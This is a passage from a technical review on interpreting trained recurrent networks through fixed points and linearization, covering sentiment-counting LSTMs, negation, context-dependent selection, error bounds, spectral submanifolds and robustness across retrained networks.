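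Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. At its fixed points, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 keeps 84 percent of its initial input and one with a time constant of 100 keeps 17 percent, so only a few modes can carry information from the first sentence to the last.

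The eigenvectors of the slowest mode showed how the network worked. The product ℓᵀBx, where ℓ is the left eigenvector and x is the input for a word, was large in magnitude for words such as "great" and "horrible", with opposite signs, and close to zero for neutral words. The right eigenvector r pointed along the curve. Positive and negative words therefore push the state in opposite directions along the curve, and it stays where it is until the next informative word, so the network in effect keeps a running count. Nearly all the trained networks worked this way, although one plain network had an unstable oscillation instead.

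The linear description was again a poor replacement for the network. Linearizing around the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10 percent of the state's size. These errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly on the task was only about 3 percent less accurate than the LSTM. A linear system can therefore do most of this task, and the larger loss of accuracy comes from using one derived from local approximations to the LSTM.

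With more than two classes, a network may need to keep more than one running count. Earlier work on text classification found that networks with N classes use N − 1 dimensions, because only the differences between the counts matter. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) tests this on a dataset with seven kinds of user request, which should require six dimensions. In networks with 20 hidden units, plain and GRU networks needed four dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variance in their states, and LSTMs needed five.

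This shows that the number of classes alone doesn't determine the dimension, though it doesn't contradict the counting mechanism. A linear readout can separate seven clusters in as few as two dimensions if they lie around a circle. The 95 percent cutoff can also miss a slow mode that carries little variance, so counting memories from the eigenvalues at the fixed points would be more direct.

### How "not" changes the next word

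A running count can't handle negation. In a linear system, the effects of inputs add up, so "bad" contributes the same amount whether or not "not" comes before it. Yet the gated networks handle negation to some extent. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of Yelp reviews, the accuracy of their GRU fell by about 4 percent, to roughly that of a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word regardless of order.

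They found the explanation by linearizing away from the fixed points. Starting from a point h* on the line, they let the network read a single word, which moved the state to a new point h′, and compared the input Jacobians at the two points:

ΔB = B(h′) − B(h*)

If ΔB is large, the word changes how the network responds to the next one. Among the 10,000 most common words, "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had a large ΔB. Less obvious words such as "poisoning" did too, so a large ΔB isn't limited to grammatical modifiers.

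Modifier words push the state off the line. The state returns over the next 5 to 10 words, and until it does, the network responds differently to words such as "good" and "bad". Two directions accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance in where the modifier words sent the state, and displacements along them decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Negating and intensifying words sent the state to different parts of the plane defined by these directions.

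Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the component of the state in this plane at every step. The GRU stopped processing modifiers correctly but still counted positive and negative words. This is stronger evidence than the geometry alone, because it shows that modifier processing depends on the plane.

The plane also explained why training had placed the network's starting state far from the line. The starting state's component in the plane acted like the word "extremely", giving more weight to the opening words of a review. Removing that component lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, while removing a random two-dimensional component had no effect.

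Finally, they built the mechanism into a simpler bag-of-words model by adding weights that switch on after a modifier and then fade, with further adjustments for the beginning and end of a review. On Yelp reviews, this raised the model's accuracy from 93.57 to 95.63 percent, compared with 95.84 percent for the GRU. On IMDB reviews, the extended model reached 90.75 percent, compared with 89.63 percent for the GRU. A mechanism that people can read and check can therefore provide most of the GRU's gain over simple counting.

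### Selecting one input and ignoring another

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) made this kind of analysis standard in neuroscience. It studied macaque monkeys that had to judge a noisy display by either its motion or its color, depending on the context. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded in complicated ways that were hard to interpret one at a time. Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network to solve the same problem and analyzed its fixed points.

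The network has one line attractor when motion is relevant and another when color is relevant. The two never exist at the same time, because context is a constant input and the fixed points depend on that input. Position along the line represents the accumulated evidence for a choice. The right eigenvector of the slow mode points along the line, and Mante and colleagues call the left eigenvector the selection vector.

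The trained network receives both inputs in both contexts and filters them internally through the selection vector. In the motion context, this vector is nearly perpendicular to the color input. Color still moves the state, but the effect decays and leaves almost no displacement along the line, as with the input (1, −2) in the two-unit example.

The weights are the same in both contexts, so something else has to turn the selection vector. For a network h(t+1) = tanh(Wh(t) + Vu(t)), the two Jacobians are

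J = DW and B = DV

where D is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each unit's tanh at the chosen point. The context input moves the fixed points to places where the units have different slopes. This changes D, and with it the eigenvectors of J. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* uses the same decomposition, adapted to differential equations, for networks that accumulate evidence according to context.

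The change in D affects B as well, which makes the mechanism harder to identify from data. What reaches the memory is the product ℓᵀBx, and the context can alter it by changing ℓ or by changing B. With subscripts for the two contexts and bars for averages over them, the difference splits exactly into two parts:

ℓ₁ᵀB₁ − ℓ₂ᵀB₂ = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)ᵀB̄ + ℓ̄ᵀ(B₁ − B₂)

The first part comes from the selection vector and the second from the input. We can compute both in a trained network, but in a brain, experimenters record only some of the neurons and can't directly measure the Jacobians. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* notes that, according to a theoretical argument from work with rats, existing recordings aren't enough to distinguish the two parts.

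Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, reached a similar result by fitting linear models directly to recordings from monkeys. A model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted the recordings as well as one in which context slightly changed the inputs. The selection vector is a sound explanation of the trained network, but it is only one of at least two candidate explanations of the monkey recordings.

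The same approach extends to more than two contexts. In *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment*, networks answer questions about causes and effects, and each question has its own line attractor. The left eigenvectors determine which inputs push the answer toward "true". The lines for questions about the same cause lay close together across 10 networks for each size of causal graph, from two to four nodes.

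### Training the linear description with the network

All of these studies linearized the network after training, which causes three practical problems. The analyst has to run a separate search for fixed points. The search returns a list of points but no rule for which one to use at a given state, so analysts usually take the nearest. The linear systems' errors also accumulate when they run for many steps.

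Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, address these problems by training the linear description together with the network. A switching linear dynamical system follows one linear rule at a time and changes rules as it runs. In their version, the rules come from the Jacobians of the recurrent network. The system has its own state a(t), and a second network E chooses the point around which to linearize:

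e(t) = E(a(t−1))

a(t) − e(t) = J(a(t−1) − e(t)) + B(u(t) − u*)

Here J and B are the recurrent network's Jacobians at e(t). The equation has no constant term, so it is accurate only if e(t) is close to a fixed point. Training therefore minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

1. the recurrent network's error on the task
2. the linear system's error on the task
3. the squared step |e(t) − F(e(t), u*)|², which pushes e(t) toward a fixed or slow point
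4. the squared distance |a(t) − h(t)|² between the two states

Smith and colleagues gave the third term a weight of 100 in their experiments, far more than any other term. After training, E gives a point for every state, so nobody has to search for fixed points or decide which one is relevant.

They tested the method on a three-bit memory task and on a version of the task from Mante and colleagues. For comparison, they linearized ordinary networks after training and predicted each step from the true previous state. The co-trained linear system had to run through the whole trial on its own, which is much harder, but it still had a smaller average error on both tasks.

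Smith and colleagues also used the method inside LFADS, a model that infers the dynamics behind recorded neural activity. The data came from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements under 108 conditions. They found that the linear system had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every time step of every trial, so a single linear system was enough to describe the generated activity for all the reaches.

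Co-training can change the network it is meant to explain. On the memory task, an ordinary GRU had stable fixed points for the eight memories and saddles between them. The co-trained GRU used eight points that were only marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. An eigenvalue of 0.975 has a time constant of about 40 steps, which is long enough for a 25-step trial but not for permanent storage. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started co-training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. But on the context-dependent task, the fixed points stayed much the same.

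This may be worthwhile for a developer who can choose which network to use, since the co-trained network solves the task and has a more accurate linear description. It doesn't help an analyst who has to explain a network already in use, because co-training may replace the mechanism that needs explaining.

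## How far from a point the linear description holds

The linear systems in the last section got the frequency of a sine wave right, but their predictions of an LSTM's state became inaccurate over the length of a review. When we can rely on such a system depends on how far from its expansion point it stays accurate and how quickly its errors grow.

### The Hartman-Grobman theorem

Smith and colleagues cite the Hartman-Grobman theorem as the theoretical support for linearizing. It applies to hyperbolic fixed points, which are those with no eigenvalue of modulus 1. In the version that *Hölder Regularity of Hartman-Grobman Theorem on Vector Bundle* (2026) gives for maps, F must also be smooth and invertible near the point. There is then a change of coordinates φ, continuous in both directions, such that

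φ(F(h)) = Jφ(h)

for every h close enough to the fixed point. In other words, φ translates each state of the network into a displacement of the linear system, and the translation stays correct from step to step while the state remains close. The eigenvalues therefore settle whether the point is an attractor, a repeller or a saddle.

The theorem doesn't specify a radius within which the linear description holds, and it doesn't bound the error of a prediction. At the one-unit network's positive attractor, φ maps a displacement of −0.5 to −2.61. A linear system that starts at −2.61 matches the network's displacement to within about 0.1 percent after five steps. But analysts don't know φ, so they start the linear system at −0.5, and after five steps its displacement is about a fifth of the network's.

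The translation can also be rough. *Linearization and Hölder Continuity for Nonautonomous Systems* (2020) notes that, even for an infinitely differentiable F, φ may stretch small distances by an unlimited factor. In general it satisfies only a Hölder condition near the point:

|φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ

with γ between 0 and 1. If C is 1 and γ is ½, two states that are 0.000001 apart can end up 0.001 apart after translation. *Geometric proof of the Grobman-Hartman Theorem* (2014) derives a value for γ from the rates at which the linear part expands and contracts.

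The restriction to hyperbolic points excludes continuous attractors. A displacement along a line of fixed points neither grows nor shrinks, so the eigenvalue in that direction is exactly 1. If the one-unit network has a weight of 1 instead of 2, its eigenvalue at zero is also 1, and the linear system keeps a displacement of 0.5 forever. The actual unit, h(t+1) = tanh(h(t)), falls from 0.5 to about 0.039 in 1,000 steps. The map h + h³ has the same linear part at zero, but its state grows without bound. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the theory but report that it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice. That is plausible for tasks of 25 steps, over which a slow drift is barely noticeable, but it does not guarantee that the linear description holds.

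### A bound on the one-step error

Taylor's theorem does give an error. For a single unit with a fixed point h*,

F(h* + δ) = h* + F′(h*)δ + ½F″(ξ)δ²

where ξ is some state between h* and h* + δ. The first two terms on the right are the linear prediction, so the error is at most ½Mδ², where M is the largest absolute value of F″ between the two states. For tanh(2h), the second derivative is −8s(1 − s²), with s = tanh(2h). At the positive attractor this gives:

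| Displacement now | Linear prediction | True next displacement | Error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.00166 | −0.00170 | 0.000032 | 0.000033 |
| −0.1 | −0.0166 | −0.0202 | 0.0036 | 0.0046 |
| −0.5 | −0.083 | −0.234 | 0.151 | 0.345 |

At −0.1, the linear prediction is about 18 percent too small, and the bound is close to the actual error. At −0.5, the prediction is too small by a factor of nearly three. The bound still holds, but it is four times as large as the prediction, so it gives little information about where the state will go.

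The same argument works for a whole network of the form h(t+1) = tanh(Wh(t) + Vu(t)). The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value, and half of that is 0.385. If the state changes by δ and the input by ε, the length of the error vector is therefore at most

0.385 |Wδ + Vε|²

Doubling an input pulse can quadruple its contribution to the error. This fits Sussillo and Barak's analysis of their moving-average network, in which they started the chain of linear systems only after each strong pulse had ended. ReLU networks, by contrast, have no curvature except at the borders between their linear regions, so the linearization is exact until the state crosses a border. After that, the bound from the second derivative no longer applies.

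### The ring around a slow point

At a slow point, the step from a nearby state has three parts: the drift c, the linear term (J − I)δ and the curvature term. Sussillo and Barak want the linear term to be larger than each of the other two. In a single direction with eigenvalue λ, this means

c/|1 − λ| < |δ| < 2|1 − λ|/M

The linear description holds at intermediate distances from the point, because the drift dominates closer in and the curvature dominates farther out. This region has been described as "annulus-like", or ring-shaped.

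In some directions, the linear term may not dominate at any displacement. If c is 0.001 and M is 0.5, the linear term dominates along a direction with λ = 0.9 for displacements between 0.01 and 0.4. With λ = 0.99, the displacement would have to be both above 0.1 and below 0.04, so no displacement qualifies. The linear term therefore never dominates along the slowest directions, which are the ones that store memories.

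The inner limit matters only if the analyst leaves out c. With c included, the one-step error is again at most ½Mδ², and the prediction is most accurate at the slow point itself. Taylor's theorem applies at any point where F is smooth, so a linear approximation around a slow point is valid for the next few steps. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that linear approximations are valid around fixed points but not around slow points. Their objection is too strong for the next few steps but right about the long run. The Hartman-Grobman theorem doesn't cover slow points, so we can't use the eigenvalues at such a point to predict where the state will finally settle.

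### Errors over many steps

Let e(t) be the difference between the network's state and the linear prediction, and let r(t) be the new error that the linearization makes at step t. Then

e(t+1) = Je(t) + r(t)

The linear system carries errors from earlier steps forward as it would a real displacement. If each step adds an error of at most r, the total error along a direction with eigenvalue λ is at most r(1 + |λ| + |λ|² + …), with one term per step. This bound stays below 1.2r for λ = 0.166 and below 100r for λ = 0.99. For λ = 1 it is r times the number of steps, and for λ = 2 it roughly doubles at every step.

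The worst of these cases is the one-unit network near zero. Starting from 0.1, the linear system predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, while the unit's actual values are 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and 0.854. The error grows from 0.003 to 0.75 in four steps, and by then the prediction is outside the range of tanh.

Errors along a memory direction persist without growing. In the LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearized, most of an error made along the slowest mode at the first word remains at the end of a review of average length. This is a large part of why the linearized network classified so badly.

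An error in the state does not necessarily produce an equally large error in the output. In *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rivkind and Barak (2015) studied large networks with random recurrent weights, in which training sets only the output weights and the output feeds back into the network. If training gives the output M target values to hold, the output near each of them follows a linear differential equation of order M, regardless of the number of units. For a single target and tanh units, they found that a disturbed output settles in a finite time even as the network approaches chaos, while the settling time of the internal activity grows without limit. An error bound for the full state could therefore greatly overestimate the error in the output. Their result is an approximation for very large networks, and they give neither a radius within which it holds nor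 an error bound.

### Disturbances that grow before they decay

So far we have followed errors along one direction at a time. This is safe if the Jacobian is normal (it commutes with its transpose), because its eigenvectors are then orthogonal. The eigenvectors of a non-normal Jacobian are typically not orthogonal, and a disturbance can then grow temporarily even though every eigenvalue is stable.

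A Jacobian with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8) has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (1, 0.8) after one step and about (2.69, 0.26) after six, and it stays larger than its original size through step 21. The eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, −0.1), are less than 6 degrees apart, and (0, 1) equals ten times the first minus ten times the second. These two large pieces nearly cancel at the start, but the second decays faster, so they soon cancel less and the disturbance grows.

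This temporary growth increases both the one-step error and the accumulated error. The one-step bound depends on the square of the displacement, so a displacement 2.7 times as large can have a curvature error about seven times as large. Errors also accumulate faster. If the linearization makes an error of 0.001 in the second unit at every step, the total would be at most 0.01 judging by the eigenvalue 0.9 alone, but the error in the first unit approaches 0.05. In a nonlinear network, the growth could also carry the state out of the region where the linear description holds, or into another basin.

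Trained networks are likely to be non-normal. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) traces the simplest form of non-normality to asymmetric interactions, where one unit affects another more than the other affects it. Training does not usually prevent this asymmetry, and *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports that the trained weight matrices it examined were non-normal.

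The strength of the growth varies a great deal, so analysts have to measure it. In the randomly connected networks of *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018), amplification occurs only in a narrow range of parameters close to instability. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) uses the angle between right eigenvectors as a rough guide, with smaller angles meaning stronger transients. For a map, the largest singular value of Jᵏ gives the exact maximum factor by which a disturbance can grow over k steps. In the example, it is 1.49 for a single step, although no eigenvalue exceeds 0.9.

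### Spectral submanifolds

To describe the dynamics farther from a fixed point, an analyst can replace the linear model's flat space with a curved surface. In a linear system, a state that starts in the space spanned by some of the eigenvectors stays in that space. A nonlinear network usually has no flat space with this property, but it may have a curved surface that the state never leaves and that is tangent, at the fixed point, to a space spanned by eigenvectors of the linearization. The smoothest such surface is called a spectral submanifold, and George Haller and Sten Ponsioen set out the theory in 2016.

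A pair of differential equations shows the idea:

ẋ = −x

ẏ = −4.5y + x²

The slow direction of the linear part is the x-axis, but a state on that axis leaves it because the x² term changes y. A state on the curve y = 0.4x² stays on it, since substituting the curve into the second equation gives −0.8x² on both sides. The gap between y and 0.4x² closes at rate 4.5, while x decays only at rate 1. After a short time, the single equation ẋ = −x therefore describes the whole system, and the curve gives y.

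If y decayed at rate 2 instead of 4.5, no curve of the form y = kx² would be invariant, because k would have to satisfy −2k = −2k + 1. This is called a resonance, because the eigenvalue left out of the reduced model, −2, is exactly twice the one kept, −1. The theory assumes there are no resonances up to an order that depends on the ratio between the fastest decay rate left out and the slowest one kept. It also selects the smoothest invariant surface. In the example with rate 4.5, the curves y = 0.4x² + c|x|^4.5 are all invariant, but only y = 0.4x², where c is zero, has more than four continuous derivatives.

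A linear system can't have two isolated fixed points or a cycle that attracts nearby trajectories. A spectral submanifold can extend far enough to include these, which makes it appealing for analysing trained networks. Marraffa and colleagues applied spectral submanifolds to three networks from neuroscience. They first located a fixed point and used its eigenvalues to choose how many dimensions to keep. They then ran the network, fitted a polynomial surface to the trajectories, and fitted a polynomial differential equation to the motion on that surface.

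| Network and condition | Units | Dimensions kept | Distance of trajectories from the surface | Normalized trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent choice, sensory input on | 100 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Context-dependent choice, sensory input off | 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sine-wave generator | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Memory for an angle | 256 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The first network performs the task of Mante and colleagues, who explained their own network with a line attractor. Marraffa and colleagues instead found that, with the sensory input off, the states near the starting point approach a single attractor along a slow curve, and this slow approach looks like a line of slow points. With the input on, there are two attractors, one for each choice, and an unstable fixed point between them on the curve.

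They also question how much the direction of the input explains. One weak input pushed the state along the curve toward the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly because the steady input had also moved the unstable fixed point, leaving the state on the correct side of it. The selection vector describes how a small input moves the state when the fixed points stay in place, so it can miss this effect when an input lasts.

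For the sine generator, the reduced model includes the nonlinear terms that stop the outward spiral, which the linearization lacks. It has an attracting cycle with a frequency of 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network. The trajectory error is still large, possibly in part because the phase drifts. Waves that differ by 0.01 Hz are in opposite phase after 50 seconds, so a reduced model can have the right cycle and still give the wrong state at a given moment.

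The third network has to remember an angle, and earlier work had explained it with a ring of slow points. On the two-dimensional surface, Marraffa and colleagues found an attractor and an unstable fixed point joined by two paths that form a closed loop. After a long enough delay, almost every angle stored on this loop drifts to the attractor. They suggest that this mechanism may be common to networks trained on short-term memory, although they analyzed only one such network.

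These models cover much more of the state space than a linearization, but the errors in the table were measured on test trajectories. The theory proves that a smooth surface exists near a suitable fixed point, not that a polynomial of order three or five stays close to that surface at every state the network might reach.

### Proved bounds for trained networks

No one seems to have published a proved bound on the error of a trained recurrent network's linearization within a stated radius of a fixed point. The existing rigorous bounds mostly concern robustness, meaning whether any small change to an input sequence could change the network's answer.

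Many of these methods also replace each unit with a linear description, but they use two lines that enclose the unit's response over a whole interval. For example, between h = 0.8575 and h = 0.9575, the curve tanh(2h) lies between two parallel lines of slope 0.202 that are only 0.001 apart. The tangent at the attractor, which fixed-point analysis provides, has slope 0.166 and is off by up to 0.0036 on the same interval, so it is not the best line for a proof.

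Enclosing gated networks is harder because an LSTM multiplies one nonlinear function by another. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses linear programming to compute enclosing planes for these products, which approach the tightest possible planes as the number of sampled points grows. But tight planes for each product don't guarantee a tight result for the whole network. Earlier work on ReLU networks found that always choosing the bounds with the smallest gap between them can give a less precise result than choosing bounds to suit the property being verified.

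The gaps between a network and its linear bounds add up over a sequence, as linearization errors do. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, report that methods based on linear bounds often become too conservative to certify inputs that are robust. The problem is worst when many units have input ranges that include zero. Lin and Hong split these ranges at zero, which makes the linear description of ReLU units exact on each side and allows tighter linear bounds for tanh. Each split multiplies the number of cases, so they refine only the time steps that matter most for the property they want to prove. On image and pen-stroke benchmarks, this certified more inputs than the unrefined bounds but took more computing time.

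*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change. A global constant has to cover every state, including the most sensitive one. For the one-unit network over ten steps, the exact constant is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because states near zero double at each step. But at the attractor, small changes shrink to about a sixth at each step, so they are about 60 million times smaller after ten steps. A useful guarantee near an attractor therefore has to be local and include a proof that the state stays in the region where the guarantee holds.

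## Checking whether the description survives retraining and perturbation

Most of the descriptions so far came from a single network or a handful. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same task gives different weights and possibly different fixed points. Analysts therefore train many networks on the task, find the fixed points of each, and compare them to see whether a description applies to the task or only to one network. They can also change one network's weights slightly to test whether the description depends on their exact values.

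### Comparing thousands of networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine-wave generator, and a version of the context-dependent task in which the network adds up one noisy input and ignores another. They varied the architecture (plain, update gate, GRU or LSTM), the activation function (tanh or ReLU), the number of units, the penalty on large weights and the random seed.

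They first compared the geometry of the networks' states. Their main measure keeps the highest-variance directions in each of two networks, then finds linear transformations that make the two sets of states as correlated as possible. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. But this measure does not reliably indicate what a network can do. In one example, a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with untrained networks than with a trained ReLU network.

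To compare the fixed points in the memory task, they started each network 100 times a short distance from every fixed point and recorded where it went. This gives a graph whose nodes are the fixed points and whose edges show the probability of moving from one to another. For the one-unit network, the graph would have three nodes, with zero leading to each attractor half of the time. The graphs of the trained networks varied much less with architecture and activation function than the geometry did. The sine generators were also similar to one another. Each had one fixed point per input frequency, and each point had a slightly unstable pair of eigenvalues close to the target frequency.

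The agreement was weaker on the context-dependent task. Every architecture produced an approximate line attractor, but the arrangement of fixed points along it depended on the activation function. Plain networks added up the input using a single mode with eigenvalue 1, while gated networks used many modes with eigenvalues near 1.

The graph comparison works only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the fewer than 10 percent of networks that didn't have the most common number. The search may have missed a point in these networks, but they are also the ones most likely to work differently, so excluding them may make the agreement look stronger than it is.

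### Tasks with several solutions

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found much more variety. They first trained a two-unit network, from 10,000 random initializations, to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 units of time. Some of the trained networks had an attractor near the target, others had a cycle that passed near it, and others passed through the target and then decayed to zero. All three kinds are correct because the task doesn't specify what happens after time 10.

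They then trained 400 plain networks on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network had to remember the size of a pulse and compare it with a second pulse after a delay. Some networks held the size at slow points. Others held it in cycles, which a search for fixed points alone would not have found, and the second pulse arrived at a random phase of the cycle. Both kinds did well on the training data, but with larger pulses and longer delays the output of a cycling network began to oscillate.

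In another task, the network had to measure the interval between two pulses and respond after an equal interval. When the second pulse came later than in training, one network responded before that pulse arrived. Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a small graph of its possible outputs and responses to input. Four graphs covered 93 percent of the 400 networks. Another type never appeared among the plain networks but was the most common among GRUs.

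These results are consistent with the earlier ones. When Turner and colleagues tested networks on context-dependent integration, they found only differences of degree. They suggest that the tasks Maheswaranathan and colleagues used leave less freedom because those tasks require an informative output at every step, while their own require one only at the end of a trial.

*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that very different dynamics can solve a memory task with a single readout time. In the task, a linear network receives a number and has to reproduce it after a fixed delay. If the weights must be as small as possible, the best solution for all but short delays is a single persistent mode, much like a line attractor. If total activity must be as small as possible, a near-optimal solution is a long chain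 of modes, which amplifies a weak signal just in time for the readout. A stable linear network has only one fixed point, the zero state, so a fixed-point search would not reveal the chain's memory.

They also show that gradient descent from small initial weights leads to a solution like the persistent mode. Agreement between trained networks may therefore partly reflect the training method. The networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues differed in many ways, but all learned by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights.

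The training objective also affects a network's attractors. In *Implementing inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors*, Xu and Barak (2020) studied recurrent networks that control a simulated agent. They trained some networks to encode the agent's position and others to encode the last wall it had met, and left a third group untrained. They then trained only the output weights on seven navigation tasks. In the networks they examined closely, those trained on position had approximate plane attractors, those trained on walls had four discrete fixed points, and the untrained network had no clear slow points. The position networks did better when obstacles moved, and the wall networks did better when the arena changed size.

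Of these studies, this one is the closest to a recurrent world model, and it suggests that knowing an agent's tasks isn't enough to predict the attractors in its state. Isolating the effect of random initialization would require comparing two world models trained on the same objective.

### What makes networks more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to find out what controls how much their solutions vary. They compared the networks' dynamics using a distance based on linear fits, and compared their recurrent weights after matching units as closely as possible. To compare behavior, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in one task, and measured how much the error varied between networks.

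| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| More units | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for high-rank or dense weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal representation from its random starting state. Huang and colleagues held this constant when they varied the number of units, because larger networks otherwise tend to learn fewer features.

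Feature learning made the networks' dynamics on the training task more similar but their behavior on longer trials more variable, possibly because they overfitted. Similar dynamics at the training length therefore don't guarantee similar long-run behavior. This matters for safety work on a model like DreamerV3, whose episodes can be much longer than its training sequences.

A developer can also narrow the range of mechanisms that networks learn by requiring them to output more. When Huang and colleagues trained networks to output the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign, the networks' dynamics became more alike and contained additional line attractors. But the average distance between networks' dynamics can fall even if two distinct mechanisms remain, so measuring it doesn't replace looking at the fixed points.

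### Why continuous attractors are fragile

Suppose that a small change in the weights shifts the map by p at a fixed point. To first order, the fixed point then moves by

(I − J)⁻¹p

which is p/(1 − λ) along a direction with eigenvalue λ. If we raise the weight of the one-unit network from 2 to 2.02, the map shifts by 0.0016 at the positive attractor, and the attractor moves by 0.0019. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, it would move 100 times as far as the map shifted. With an eigenvalue of 1, the formula has no finite answer, and most changes destroy a continuum of fixed points instead of moving it.

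Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give a two-unit example:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

The two units inhibit each other with weights of −1, and every state on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along the segment and −2 across it, so the network can store a graded value as a position on the segment. If we weaken both weights to −0.99, only one fixed point remains, an attractor in the middle. If we strengthen them to −1.01, there are attractors at the two ends and a saddle between them.

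The change is much smaller over short times. The difference x₁ − x₂ shrinks by about 1 percent per unit of time in the first case and grows at about the same rate in the second. After 10 units, the stored value is off by about 10 percent. After 1,000 units, the first network has lost the value and the second has kept at most one bit of it.

Ságodi and colleagues also perturbed a six-neuron model of how fruit flies keep track of their heading. The model stores the heading angle on a ring of fixed points. Random weight changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. Across a range of sizes, the number of fixed points depended on the direction of the weight change, not its size.

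### Why the slow surface persists

The ring survived all of these changes. Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem by Neil Fenichel, which applies to a smooth system with a connected, bounded surface of fixed points that includes its edges. The surface must also be normally hyperbolic, which for an attractor means that nearby states return to it at rates that stay above some positive minimum. After a small enough change in the dynamics, a surface of the same shape exists close to the old one and still attracts nearby states. States on the new surface remain there, except possibly at an edge, and drift along it at a speed proportional to the size of the change.

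If the drift never exceeds a speed v, a stored value moves by at most vt in time t. This bound could contribute to a proof only if someone proves that the speed limit holds over the whole surface. The theorem also doesn't give how small a change has to be for a particular network.

Ságodi and colleagues tested whether training produces such surfaces. They trained plain, GRU and LSTM networks to remember an angle, adding noise to the state during training. They report a slow ring in every solution but describe its structure in detail only for a representative set. Most rings contained alternating attractors and saddles, in varying numbers. The loop in Marraffa and colleagues' angle network, where they found one attractor and one unstable point, fits this pattern. In some of the other networks Ságodi and colleagues trained, the state kept cycling slowly around the ring.

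At the training length of 256 steps, the memory error stayed within the bound. Much later, the stored angle had drifted to one of the attractors, and the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Networks that performed equally well at 256 steps could therefore have very different errors later.

This is a good defence of continuous attractors as explanations of memory over a limited time, but it doesn't cover every memory network. It assumes that the state stays on a surface that matches the stored value and that the network resists noise. Ságodi and colleagues note that effectively feedforward solutions, such as the chain of Qian and Pehlevan, don't satisfy the first assumption.

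### Adding noise to the weights

Sussillo and Barak tested whether their description survives perturbation in the network that averages its last two input pulses. They added independent Gaussian noise to its recurrent weights, made 50 perturbed networks at each noise level, and ran each on 1,000 examples. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.006, the mean squared error was still below 0.01 on average, compared with about 10⁻⁷ without noise. The typical output error therefore rose from about 0.0003 to as much as 0.1, for pulses between −1 and 1. In the perturbed network they examined, the sheet of slow points was still in about the same place, but the speed was higher at every point and the output drifted. One fixed point had separated from the sheet.

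We can estimate how much drift to expect. A small change ΔJ in the Jacobian changes an eigenvalue by about

ℓᵀΔJr

where ℓ and r are its left and right eigenvectors, scaled as before. If they are parallel and the units aren't saturated, weight noise of 0.006 typically changes the eigenvalue by about 0.006. Over the longest gap between pulses, 30 units of time, a stored value would then shrink or grow by up to about 20 percent, which is consistent with the measured error. The eigenvalue is more sensitive if ℓ and r point in very different directions.

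A weight-noise test should use noise as large as the changes the network will undergo, such as when developers round its weights to save memory. The test is less informative about further training, which changes many weights in a coordinated way and can alter the mechanism more than random noise of the same size.

### Facts about the task and facts about one network

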